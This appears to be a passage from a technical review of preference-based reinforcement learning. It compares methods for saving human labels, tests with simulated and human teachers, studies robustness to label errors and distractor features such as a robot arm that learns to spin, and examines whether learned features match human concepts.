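All four policies opened the door in at least 95% of simulated attempts, so the differences on that task appeared only on the real arm. The results are good evidence that SENIOR's policies transfer better, but they don't measure a saving in human labels. The comparison also used only the best of several runs for each method.

*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoLiCER, which asks about segments that the current policy would be likely to produce. A replay buffer also contains behaviour that the agent has since abandoned, and answers about it may no longer help. This sampling can make the reward model overfit to a narrow range of early answers, so PoLiCER also resets the reward model and critic when the critic's outputs suggest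 a problem. Heo and colleagues report consistent improvements over existing methods on locomotion and manipulation tasks.

*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also concentrates on behaviour near the current policy, but explores the poorly covered parts of it and mixes familiar and unfamiliar segments in its questions. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimal design, a statistical method for choosing the most informative measurements. On a simulated cart with a pole, it reached the highest reward of three related algorithms with far fewer questions. Like exploration, all of these methods affect the feature differences $\Delta_i$ in the inequality for linear rewards.

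### Saving labels through optimisation and planning

Some of the saving may have little to do with what the reward model has learned. Training pushes the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly, which are often actions it overrates. In *STAR* (2025), Bai, Zhao and colleagues add two corrections to PEBBLE. They soften the preference labels, as in their 2024 method. They also train a second critic using only actions in the replay buffer, and penalise the policy for straying from the actions that this critic rates highly.

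On Window Open, the success rate was 10% without either correction, 41% with softened labels alone, 50% with the penalty alone and 65% with both. On Cheetah-run, STAR's value estimates were 7% too high, compared with 25% for Meta-Reward-Net and 32% for SURF. Neither correction adds data, better questions or a self-supervised objective.

Bai and colleagues also compared four methods on three tasks of each kind, with 100 to 4,000 labels. The scores are fractions of SAC's performance with the true reward.

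| Tasks | PEBBLE | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Meta-World | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Meta-Reward-Net did much better than PEBBLE on Meta-World here, but no better in the *SENIOR* experiments, which used different tasks and budgets. Differences like this make it risky to combine label savings from different papers.

UBP2's planning replaces the exploration phase but takes more computation. At every step during the labelling period, it considers 512 possible action sequences and refines them six times. Its budgets ranged from 500 labels for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering a nail. Its success rate, averaged over training, was 76.1%, compared with 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net. Choosing questions in the ordinary way lowered this to 69.3%, and removing the bonus for uncertainty about what happens next lowered it by about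 as much. On Door Open, one common rule for choosing questions cut the average success rate from 70.7% to 0.1%, so a good model of the environment can't make up for badly chosen questions.

### Whether these gains rule out better features

Better exploration, better choice of questions and better optimisation can each produce gains as large as those reported for better features. These gains might add up, so features could still matter, but few studies have tested this by running the methods together under the same conditions.

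The REED experiments compared REED with RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net. REED usually did better on locomotion with very few labels, but had no clear advantage on manipulation. The experiments for SENIOR, STAR and UBP2 included neither REED nor FB-PbRL. Nabail and colleagues describe REED as using a dataset collected in advance, which may be why they left it out. However, REED can also learn from the agent's own replay buffer during training.

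FB-PbRL is harder to compare fairly because it learns from fixed recordings, while most of these methods collect their own experience. One could give an online method the same 5 million steps at the start, or count those steps towards FB-PbRL's total. Otherwise, comparing label counts alone would favour the method with more uncounted data.

### Simulated teachers and real people

Nearly all these savings come from experiments with simulated teachers. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested simulated teachers against human ones in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries to compare clips of the simulated walker, and trained agents to stand, walk and run. Each agent got 1,000 labels in ten rounds, either from people or from a program that never erred. For the human labels, fifty people judged each pair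 of clips, and the majority answer became the label.

| Task | People, up to the last round | Program, up to the last round | People, afterwards | Program, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

(The scores are normalised returns, averaged over ten runs.)

Human labels and the program's labels worked equally well until the last round, after which the agents trained on the program's labels did better. In a separate test of only the first round, where people and the program labeled the same pairs, the human labels led to better agents on all three tasks. People called many of these early pairs ties, whereas the program always picked a winner. When two clips are almost equally aimless, a forced choice probably trains the reward model to give weight to a trivial difference.

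Metcalf and colleagues think that people fell behind later because they struggle to compare clips that are all close to the target behaviour. But the participants agreed with each other more in the later rounds, especially about standing, the task on which their answers matched the program's least and their agent fell furthest behind. They may have shared an idea of good standing that the benchmark's reward doesn't capture. If so, part of the measured gap reflects that difference rather than poor judgement by the participants.

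Agreement did not make a label more useful either. When Metcalf and colleagues trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the agents did worse at standing and walking than with 100 random pairs, and about equally well at running.

The number of labels also greatly understates the work involved. Participants gave about 280,000 answers to produce the 3,000 labels that trained the three agents, which would take 230 to 390 hours at three to five seconds per answer. A single owner's answers would take less time to collect but would probably be noisier than a majority vote of 50.

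Noise can increase the number of labels needed. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that on most Atari games human answers did as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. At that rate, 5,500 human answers do about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. They suggest human error, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling as possible reasons.

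These studies compare teachers, but a saving carries over only if the better method stays better when people answer. The crowd study can't show this for REED, because every agent trained on preferences used REED's prediction task. The best evidence so far is for other methods. In Muslimani and Taylor's trial with 16 people, pretraining on bad behaviour beat plain PEBBLE, as it had in simulation. STAR also did well on recorded behaviour with human labels, though by less than its headline suggests:

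| Tasks | Ordinary reward network | Best rival | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 20.2 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| Hopper and walker | 62.4 | 88.7 | 91.5 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 79.3 | 77.0 |

The paper claims an average improvement of 29.7% over the state of the art on the first two groups, but STAR beats the best competing method by only 5% on the first and 3% on the second. FB-PbRL's results with human labels were also mixed.

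*SENIOR* might help more when people label the pairs than when a program does, because it picks pairs that should be easy to tell apart, and a program can compare any pair easily. This is still a guess, since its experiments used a scripted teacher, and success dropped sharply when 10% of the answers were wrong.

### Why locomotion and manipulation differ

REED helps most on locomotion tasks, while query selection, exploration and optimisation methods help most on manipulation tasks, most likely because the two kinds of task are limited by different things.

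Almost any clip of a walking robot shows some speed, height and balance to judge. These also affect the next state, so a network that learns to predict that state will probably learn useful features. In manipulation, most early clips show an arm that never touches the object. If 2% of clips show the arm moving a door handle, only about 4% of random pairs contain such a clip, or 10 pairs out of 250. If exploration raises the share of such clips to 20%, about 90 of the 250 pairs contain one. Better features cannot supply the missing comparisons. FB-PbRL had a similar problem in its maze, where the recordings rarely reached one of the goals.

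Manipulation also lets REED's prediction task succeed through shortcuts, such as matching the goal's position.

The scores exaggerate the contrast because a robot that walks at half the target speed still earns a partial return, while one that opens a door almost far enough counts as a failure. A small improvement near the threshold can therefore look like a large saving in labels. With five runs, one run that crosses the threshold can raise the average success rate by 20 percentage points.

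The pattern has exceptions, since results also vary among locomotion tasks. When UBP2 learned from images, it beat the non-planning methods on Walker-walk but lost to them on Cheetah-run.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several changes, could show how much each one saves. Three changes would be enough to start with:

- **Coverage:** the agent explores before the first question, or takes the same number of random steps.
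- **Augmentation:** the reward model trains on cropped clips, or on whole ones.
- **Features:** the reward model also learns to predict the next state, or learns from preferences alone.

This gives eight combinations. All of them should use the same reward network, policy algorithm and rule for choosing questions, with settings fixed beforehand on other tasks. The agent trained on the true reward should get the same early experience as the others. Lee and colleagues did this in *B-Pref* by giving SAC and PPO the exploration phase too.

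The useful result would be the number of labels each combination needs to reach, say, 80% of the true-reward agent's return. If the plain method needs 800 labels and adding either exploration or prediction cuts this to 400, adding both might cut it to 200, which would suggest they solve separate problems. If the method still needs 350 labels with both, they mostly provide the same benefit, and summing their published savings would overstate the total.

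Testing all eight combinations at three label budgets on two locomotion and two manipulation tasks, with ten runs each, would take 960 runs. For a given task and budget, each change could then be judged by comparing the 40 runs with it to the 40 without it. If the standard deviation of returns between runs is 0.25, as it was for REED on Button Press, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, compared with 0.11 for ten runs against ten.

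Better features lead to a better policy, which collects better data, so the first version of the experiment would measure the total saving in labels, including the effect of that data. A second version could measure the saving from the features alone by using two fixed sets of recordings, one varied and one narrow, and training a new policy on each finished reward. To test whether the same changes save people time, researchers could repeat the plain method, the three single changes and the full combination with human teachers, and record the minutes spent as well as the answers given.

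## Whether the learned rewards are more robust

Most of the savings in labels were measured in experiments where the teacher never errs and most of the inputs are relevant. A robot in someone's home would have neither advantage. A learned reward is robust if it still leads to good behaviour under worse conditions, but researchers use the word for coping with three different problems. The teacher may give wrong labels. The reward model may receive distractor features, which don't affect the true reward but correlate with it in the data. Or the agent may optimise the reward so hard that it reaches states unlike any in the labelled clips, where the reward may be wrong.

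A reward that is robust to one of these problems can still fail at another. Suppose the teacher wants the hopping robot to travel, and the robot has a lamp that lights up when its motor runs fast. The reward model might tolerate a few wrong answers from the teacher but still have learned to reward the lit lamp. This mistake does no visible harm until an agent discovers that it can light the lamp without travelling, by running the motor at full speed while lying on its back.

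Self-supervised training could plausibly help with all three, because wrong labels can't corrupt the prediction task and the replay buffer contains more varied behaviour than the labelled clips.

### How much REED loses when the teacher errs

Averaged over tasks, label budgets and four simulated teachers, contrastive REED scores 0.68, PEBBLE 0.53 and distillation REED 0.47. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that learning the environment's dynamics helps most when labels are wrong or scarce. But two of the four teachers, oracle and equal, never prefer the worse segment, so a method can raise its average just by doing well with correct labels.

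A fairer test compares each method's score with the oracle teacher to its own score with the mistake teacher, which gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The table shows these scores as normalised returns, averaged over the label budgets in the appendix of Metcalf and colleagues, with the share of the oracle score that remains in brackets.

| Task | PEBBLE | Distillation REED | Contrastive REED |
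|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.53 → 0.47 (89%) | 0.77 → 0.63 (82%) | 0.81 → 0.68 (84%) |
| Cheetah-run | 0.64 → 0.59 (92%) | 0.78 → 0.69 (88%) | 0.78 → 0.68 (87%) |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.61 → 0.49 (80%) | 0.97 → 0.54 (55%) | 0.99 → 0.58 (58%) |
| Button Press | 0.56 → 0.39 (70%) | collapsed | 0.59 → 0.55 (93%) |
| Sweep Into | 0.28 → 0.20 (69%) | collapsed | 0.38 → 0.27 (71%) |

On all three locomotion tasks, REED still scores higher than PEBBLE when the teacher errs, but its score drops more than PEBBLE's. On the quadruped, contrastive REED's lead shrinks from 0.38 to 0.09. The lead clearly grows only on Button Press, from 0.03 to 0.16.

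These percentages are somewhat unfair to REED, because faulty labels do little harm to an agent that has learned little. With 50 labels on the walker, PEBBLE scores 0.21 with correct labels and 0.22 with faulty ones. Comparing the methods at budgets where they score about the same with correct labels avoids this problem. On the quadruped, PEBBLE with 2,000 labels falls from 0.94 to 0.55, and contrastive REED with 200 labels falls from 0.95 to 0.53. On the walker, PEBBLE with 1,000 labels falls from 0.85 to 0.76, and contrastive REED with 200 falls from 0.84 to 0.69. So REED keeps most of its saving in labels when the teacher makes errors, but a REED agent is no less sensitive to those errors than a PEBBLE agent that does equally well with correct labels.

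On Button Press, most of the improvement seems to come from REED's network rather than the prediction task. PEBBLE with the new network and no prediction task keeps 88% of its original score, falling from 0.66 to 0.58.

REED does better with the noisy teacher, which makes mistakes mostly when two segments are nearly equal. Contrastive REED keeps 96% of its score on the walker (95% for PEBBLE), 97% on the cheetah (87%) and 79% on the quadruped (77%). A wrong answer about a close pair is less misleading, so the noisy teacher is an easier test.

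The algorithm that trains the policy may matter at least as much as the reward model's features. On the quadruped, plain Preference PPO falls only from 0.79 to 0.77 with the mistake teacher. (Luck probably played some part, since at one budget its score rose from 0.56 to 0.81 when the labels got worse.)

### Corrupted labels and pretrained features

FB-PbRL, which fits a task vector to features learned beforehand, also keeps its lead when some labels are wrong. According to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, its return on the quadruped falls gradually as the share of artificially corrupted labels rises to 20%. On the walker, its return changes little until the share reaches 20%.

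The fine-tuned version stays ahead partly because its lead was so large. It could lose a quarter of its return on the quadruped, or two thirds on the walker, and still beat the best competing method. The comparison also uses one fixed score for that method, so it doesn't show which of the two loses less.

The corruption is also milder than the noise level suggests. The program replaces a clear preference with either the opposite preference or a tie. If it does both equally often, a noise level of 20% reverses only 10% of the clear preferences. At noise levels near 50%, FB-PbRL and a rival method both did much worse, and the gap between them narrowed.

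### Comparing sets of clips instead of pairs

The Bradley-Terry loss makes wrong labels harmful because the most obvious mistakes cause the largest updates. If the total rewards a model predicts for two segments differ by 4.6, a wrong label has about 100 times the effect of a correct one.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, avoid this loss. Their method, SARA, works offline in four steps:

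1. Split up the labelled pairs into a set of preferred clips and a set of rejected ones. Clips from tied pairs go into both.
2. Divide each set at random into two halves, and use a transformer network to turn each half into a single embedding. The random division changes in every pass over the data.
3. Train the network with a contrastive loss that pulls the two preferred halves together, pulls the two rejected halves together, and pushes preferred and rejected halves apart.
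4. Embed the whole preferred set as one vector, $z_p^*$, and reward the agent at each step for the similarity between its behaviour so far, $z_t$, and that vector:

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p^*)$$

If 20 of 100 labels are wrong, 80 of the 100 clips in the preferred set still belong there, and the embedding can mostly reflect what they have in common. The drawback is that SARA ignores which clips were compared with each other. A mediocre walk counts as preferred if it was compared with a fall, and as rejected if it was compared with an excellent walk.

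Rajaram and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in human preference datasets of 100 to 500 pairs, and ran each method eight times. Preference Transformer is a reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry loss. The filtered version drops the worst-fitting labels along with their pairs, up to 30% of the dataset. DPPO trains a policy from preferences without a reward model. The table shows average returns over four locomotion datasets and two datasets of a robot arm working in a kitchen.

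| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | With filtering | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

SARA and Preference Transformer start with almost the same score, but at a 20% error rate SARA has lost almost nothing and Preference Transformer has lost about ten points. Because they start so close, the difference reflects sensitivity to errors, unlike in REED's results.

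But a stable return doesn't always mean a stable reward. On the hopper's medium-expert data, the correlation between SARA's reward and the true reward fell from 0.55 to 0.14 when 20% of the labels were wrong, yet the return rose from 80 to 85. On one kitchen dataset, the correlation was only 0.06 with the original labels, yet the return was about 50. A method that ignored the labels and copied good recordings would be unaffected by label errors, so these results should be compared with the zero-reward baseline that Luu and colleagues used for VOTP.

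Rajaram and colleagues also compared SARA with a version that learns from individual clips. On the hopper's medium-replay data with 10% of labels flipped, SARA scored 84 and the individual-clip version 65, but the two were about equal on the walker's medium-expert data. The individual-clip version also goes back to a Bradley-Terry reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from treating clips as a set.

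SARA is not self-supervised, because its contrastive loss depends on the labels. Its results suggest that changing how the reward uses labels may protect against errors better than adding a prediction task. Pretraining SARA's network on unlabelled clips could combine the two approaches.

### High accuracy and a spinning arm

Correct labels don't guarantee a usable reward either. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gave reward models 52,326 correct labels and all the inputs needed to work out the true reward. In its three main tasks, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target (Reacher), a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot arm scratches an itch on a person's arm.

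They made the training clips by replacing a share of an expert agent's actions, from none to all, with random ones. They then tested each reward model on 1,770 pairs of new clips and trained an agent on the learned reward for a million steps. The results are averages over three runs.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
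| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning algorithm succeeded in maximising the learned reward, so it wasn't the cause of the problem. In Reacher, the agent trained on the learned reward had a return of 45.0 under that reward, compared with 3.4 for the agent trained on the true reward. The worse agent also had the higher return under the learned reward in the other two tasks.

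In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun. The clips contained slightly more states with both high speed and high reward than chance would produce, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The agent spun far faster than any arm in the clips, so even this small weight produced a huge predicted reward.

The feeding robot moved its spoon behind the person's head. In nearly every clip, the spoon approached from the front, where a reward equal to the signed distance to the mouth (negative in front, positive behind) gives the same score as one that penalises absolute distance. A spoon 30 centimetres in front of the mouth scores −0.3 under both rewards. A spoon 30 centimetres behind it should also score −0.3, but the signed distance gives it +0.3, which is higher than the score of 0 for feeding the person.

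More labels helped with feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 labels to 60% with 52,326. They made little difference in Reacher, where success rose from 4% to 10%, or in scratching, where it never exceeded 2%. The largest dataset covers a limited range of behaviour, because its labels compare every possible pair of just 324 clips. The number of labels also overstates how much information they contain, since a sorting program could work out all 52,326 from fewer than 2,500 comparisons.

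### Removing distractors and adding a missing concept

Reacher's true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the size of the action, but the reward model's inputs also include the joint angles, joint speeds and target position. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractors, performance improved dramatically, and it got worse almost in proportion to the number they left in. Removing distractors didn't help with the feeding task, because the reward model was misusing a relevant input, the distance between spoon and mouth.

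Scratching has a different problem. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all the inputs needed to check these conditions, including the tool's previous position. It still failed after Tien and colleagues removed the distractors and tried more data and larger networks. Performance rose sharply when they added one input, "scratched", which showed whether the robot had just made a valid scratch.

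The study didn't test self-supervised features, but these results suggest that such features would need to combine the tool's position and force into "scratched", since the reward model already had the position and force themselves. Predicting the next state requires both, but it doesn't require the combined feature unless scratching changes what happens next. A person could teach that concept directly, as in the work on feature traces by Bobu and colleagues.

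Compressing the inputs also risks removing information that the reward model needs. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the reward model in the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed that information. A self-supervised network that dropped a few small food particles from its features would probably cause the same failure.

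Label errors made the agents do far worse, even though fewer than 3% of the noisy teacher's labels were wrong. The reward models were still as accurate on new pairs as those trained with a perfect teacher. A reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

Locomotion benchmarks may hide these problems. Tien and colleagues also tested a running cheetah, whose reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. With 7,140 labels or more, the learned reward no longer gave a worse agent a clearly higher score than the agent trained on the true reward. REED's gains are largest on locomotion tasks, so they provide little evidence about how it would handle distractors.

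### A distractor that prediction would keep

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid worlds with deliberate distractors. In three of them, the agent has to carry a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In clips where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water is a near-perfect sign of success.

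The agent's movements determine the ripples, so a network trained to predict the next state is likely to encode them. Prediction favours predictable features, whether or not the teacher cares about them. It could help the network ignore a lamp that flickers at random, because encoding the flicker wouldn't improve the prediction. But it would probably keep most of Reacher's distractors, including the speed that led the arm to spin, because the joint angles and speeds largely determine where the arm will be next.

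For example, suppose the reward model has two features, one for being at the goal and one for calm water, and each is either 0 or 1. They are equal at every step of the labelled clips, so training from zero gives them the same weight, say 0.5. In a 20-step episode, an agent that stops at once gets 0.5 per step from the calm water, or 10 in total. If the goal is 8 steps away, an agent that walks there gets nothing on the way and then 1 for each of the remaining 12 steps, for a total of 12. If the goal is 12 steps away, the walking agent gets only 8, so standing still gets more reward. The same learned reward can therefore work in one room and fail in a larger one.

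A good counter-argument is that the prediction task also trains on the replay buffer, which probably contains steps where the agent stopped short of the goal. Training on these steps encourages the network to represent position and ripples separately. If it trained only on the labelled clips, it could merge them into a single feature for having arrived, and the reward layer couldn't separate them. With separate features, the answer to a single question about an agent standing still in the wrong place could show which one matters.

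But someone still has to ask the teacher that question, since the unlabelled steps don't show what the teacher wants. REED picks the pairs on which its reward models disagree, which may produce the right question. Tien and colleagues found that new questions don't always solve the problem. Fifty times, they added clips from the latest agent to the comparisons and retrained the reward model and the agent. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs stayed high, but the agent still behaved poorly.

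Chen and colleagues had more success by choosing clips more carefully. Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of clips and estimates which new clip would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. A few comparisons determine that clip's place in the list, and IMPEC then infers labels for every other pair that includes it. With the same number of comparisons, the average return over five runs rose from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty room, and from 8.7 to 17.7 in a room with lava. Much of the gain came from avoiding runs in which the reward model learned the wrong goal entirely. IMPEC made little difference in two of the six tasks, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also kept label errors rare in their experiments, although one wrong comparison could misplace a clip and so produce many wrong labels.

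### An agent that does nothing

Hard optimisation often turns a small error in a learned reward into a large one. For example, a reward model that slightly favours speed ranks ordinary clips correctly, and the error shows only when an agent is trained to maximise the reward. A natural remedy is to penalise the agent for leaving the training data. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to tell familiar behaviour from new behaviour, and subtracted a penalty based on its output. The results got even worse, because the agent could also exploit errors in the second network. Bai and colleagues did better with STAR, which penalises the policy for straying from actions in its replay buffer.

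Brown and colleagues found an extreme case when they used Bayesian REX to evaluate agents for Atari games. A policy that did nothing had the highest average predicted return of the policies they compared, but its true score was zero. The 12 ranked recordings all showed someone playing, so the data contained no evidence of how bad doing nothing is. A game in which nothing happens may also run for a long time, so even a small reward per step can add up.

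Their lower bound, the return that a policy should reach under 95% of the sampled rewards, exposed the problem. Suppose there are 100 sampled rewards. An agent that plays the game gets a return of 50 under all of them. An idle agent gets 200 under 90 of them and −1,000 under the other ten. The idle agent has the higher average, 80 against 50, but its lower bound is −1,000, while the playing agent's is 50. The sampled rewards assign similar values to familiar behaviour but different values to behaviour that no recording shows.

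This kind of check could make up for self-supervised features' tendency to keep distractors. If the features include both the goal and the ripples, some sampled rewards will depend mostly on the goal and others mostly on calm water. An agent that stops immediately will do badly under the rewards that depend mostly on the goal, so the bound will be low. Keeping a distractor is then less harmful than dropping something relevant, because sampling can't reveal the omission.

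FB-PbRL might also limit hard optimisation because, with frozen features, the agent can only choose from a family of policies that it learned before seeing any labels, so it can't develop a new behaviour just to exploit the reward. Fine-tuning loosens this restriction. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* also argues that fitting a separate reward model leads to over-optimisation. Its evidence is that the rewards predicted by such a model bunch together in the middle of the range, and that using them to select a policy gives much lower returns on two walker tasks. But bunched predictions are a sign that the reward model fits poorly, not evidence that an agent has exploited it.

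The closest to direct evidence that REED learns more robust rewards is that new agents trained on its frozen rewards did better than those trained on PEBBLE's. However, the tasks had no added distractors, and a new agent with the same training time may not expose many more errors in the reward than the original agent did.

### Testing features by the behaviour they produce

None of these experiments combines the same self-supervised objectives with deliberate distractors and measures an agent's behavior. Such a test would be fairly easy to run on the existing tasks. It should vary the type of distractor, because each type probably affects prediction differently.

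| Distractor | Example | Likely effect of next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A flickering lamp | Drops it |
| Caused by the agent | Ripples in a glass | Keeps it |
| Constant within an episode | The colour of a box | The contrastive loss keeps it |
| None, but a relevant input has a misleading range | A spoon that is always in front of the mouth | Keeps the input without correcting its use |

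The reward models should all use the same network architecture and preference labels. One would train on preferences alone, a second would also learn to predict the next state, and a third would instead learn to reconstruct the current state and action alongside the preferences. The REED experiments lacked this third model as a control. A further group could use pretrained, frozen features.

The unlabelled data should come in two versions, one where the distractor follows the true reward as closely as it does in the labelled clips, and one where the two often diverge. If prediction helps only with the second version, the benefit comes from seeing more varied states. If it helps with both, the prediction task itself must favour the relevant features. Repeating the test with 10% of the labels wrong would show whether label errors and distractors worsen each other's effects, as they did for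 Tien and colleagues.

Accuracy on new pairs would be a poor measure of success, given the 96.6% accuracy in Reacher. Researchers should instead freeze each reward model, train new agents on it from scratch, and record both the learned and the true return throughout training. Both returns should rise at first. If the true return then starts to fall while the learned return keeps rising, that point would show how much optimisation the reward can withstand.

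## Whether the features come closer to human concepts

People tend to describe what they want from a robot with phrases like "keep it upright" or "don't crowd me". If a reward model had a feature for each of these concepts, it could learn a new preference from a few labels, and an engineer could check what it had learned. Self-supervised training might produce such features, but the evidence depends heavily on how one measures closeness to human concepts.

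### Three measures that can disagree

One measure is the linear probe, the regression test from the SIRL user study, which measures how well a linear formula can recover a named quantity, such as height, from the frozen features. Another is agreement about similarity. A person sees three items and picks the odd one out. The two items with the most similar features form a pair, and the third counts as the model's choice. The score is how often the model's choice matches the person's. The last measure is transfer, which is how well the features support learning the preferences of someone whose labels were not used to train the features.

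Suppose a person cares only about a mug's height above the table, $h$, and its distance from a laptop, $l$. Let $c$ be a number that represents the mug's colour.

| Features | Linear probe finds $h$ and $l$ | Agrees with the person about similarity | New preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$, $l$ | Yes | Yes | Easy to learn |
| $h + l$, $h - l$ | Yes | Yes | Easy to learn |
| $h$, $l$, $10c$ | Yes | No, colour dominates | Labels must first teach the reward to ignore colour |
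| $2h + l$ | No | Only partly | Only those close to $2h + l$ |

The last row shows how a feature can predict rewards without matching any human concept. If the owner's reward today is $2h + l$, this feature predicts every choice perfectly, but people don't think of twice the height plus the distance as a single concept. Training on one person's preferences encourages such blends because the loss depends only on the total reward.

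The features in the second row do well on all three measures, though neither is a concept by itself. This has little effect on a reward layer, which can add them to get $2h$, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to read the features or edit one of them.

### SIRL in two simulated worlds

SIRL trains its features on judgements of which two of three clips are most alike. Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL in simulation, where they knew the true features, using a linear probe and transfer to new preferences.

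| | Grid world | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a clip | 19 numbers | 2,037 numbers |
| What it contains | Nine positions on a 5-by-5 grid and a final angle | The positions and orientations of all joints and objects at 21 moments |
| True features | Distances from two obstacles and a laptop, and the size of the angle | Height above the table, how upright the gripper is, horizontal distance from the laptop, and distance from a person |

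(The distance from the person counts as shorter when the arm moves in front of them than when it moves to their side.)

They compared SIRL with four other ways of getting an embedding of six numbers:

- **Autoencoder:** a network learns to reconstruct the clip from the embedding, with no human input.
- **One person's preferences:** the embedding comes from a reward model trained on an ideal user who weighs all four features equally.
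- **Many people's preferences:** the same, but with separate rewards for 10 or 50 simulated people on top of a shared embedding.
- **Random:** the network keeps its initial random weights.

SIRL and the preference-trained embeddings used the same number of answers, from 100 to 1,000. For the transfer test, Bobu and colleagues drew 20 new rewards at random, trained a reward network for each on 10 to 190 preference labels, and measured each network's accuracy on new pairs.

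In the grid world, SIRL's features predicted the true ones better than any other method's. The embedding trained on 50 people's preferences did worse than random weights. SIRL also gave the most accurate rewards, and it did about as well with 100 similarity answers as with 1,000. On the robot arm, it needed many more answers, but with 1,000 it again did best on both measures.

The autoencoder's rewards were about as accurate as the other baselines' in the grid world, but much less accurate on the robot arm. Most of the 2,037 numbers in the robot arm task describe joints and orientations, so a network compressing them into six will probably use those six to represent the arm's overall path.

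More surprisingly, random embeddings often did better than preference-trained ones. All the baselines could keep adjusting their embeddings during the transfer test, so a random embedding meant starting from scratch. Pretraining on other preferences was often worse than that, probably because the network had learned features that only correlated with those preferences.

The comparison favours SIRL in two ways. The simulated person answered similarity queries by computing the four true features and picking the two closest clips, so the answers were based directly on the features that the probe tests for. A choice among three pairs also carries up to 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for a preference, so the same number of answers can give SIRL more information.

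The result is weak evidence about self-supervised training in general. An autoencoder tells us little about a network that predicts what happens next, because its training doesn't favour information about what the robot's actions change. Bobu and colleagues didn't test dynamics prediction, and REED's task couldn't have run unchanged on their clips, which contained states but no actions. Prediction might well preserve the positions of the gripper and the laptop better than reconstruction does. But the distance between them is a nonlinear function of those positions, and predicting the next state may not require computing it. The "scratched" feature in the robustness experiments posed the same problem.

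### What unlabelled data leave open

In a disentangled representation, each feature changes with one underlying factor and not with the others. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no unsupervised method can find such a representation for arbitrary data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

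The setting is a world in which independent factors $z$, such as a robot's speed and height, generate the observations $x$. The theorem covers any number of factors above one. It shows that there are infinitely many reversible functions $f$ with two properties:

1. Every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$, almost everywhere.
2. $f(z)$ has exactly the same probability distribution as $z$.

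So the same observations could equally have come from a world whose factors are $f(z)$. A method that uses only the observations can't distinguish the two worlds, and any representation that is disentangled in one is entangled in the other.

For example, let speed $s$ and height $h$ be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

$$u = \frac{s + h}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s - h}{\sqrt{2}}$$

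Then $u$ and $v$ are also independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. No number of images could show that $s$ and $h$ are the "real" factors. Normal distributions make this easy because rotation leaves them unchanged, but the theorem also covers distributions that rotation changes, such as uniform ones.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple images. The random seed and the settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. The researchers found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels, and no evidence that more disentangled features reduced the number of labels needed for later tasks.

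That last result makes sense for a linear reward. If the teacher's reward is $2s + 3h$, it is also $3.54u - 0.71v$, and either way there are two weights to learn. So the theorem is a smaller threat to saving labels than to the hope that people will be able to read the features. (A nonlinear $f$ would be worse, because a linear reward layer couldn't undo it.)

### What time and actions add

The theorem concerns separate observations, whereas a replay buffer contains sequences with actions. Locatello and colleagues note that videos can provide extra structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally recover the true factors in practice.

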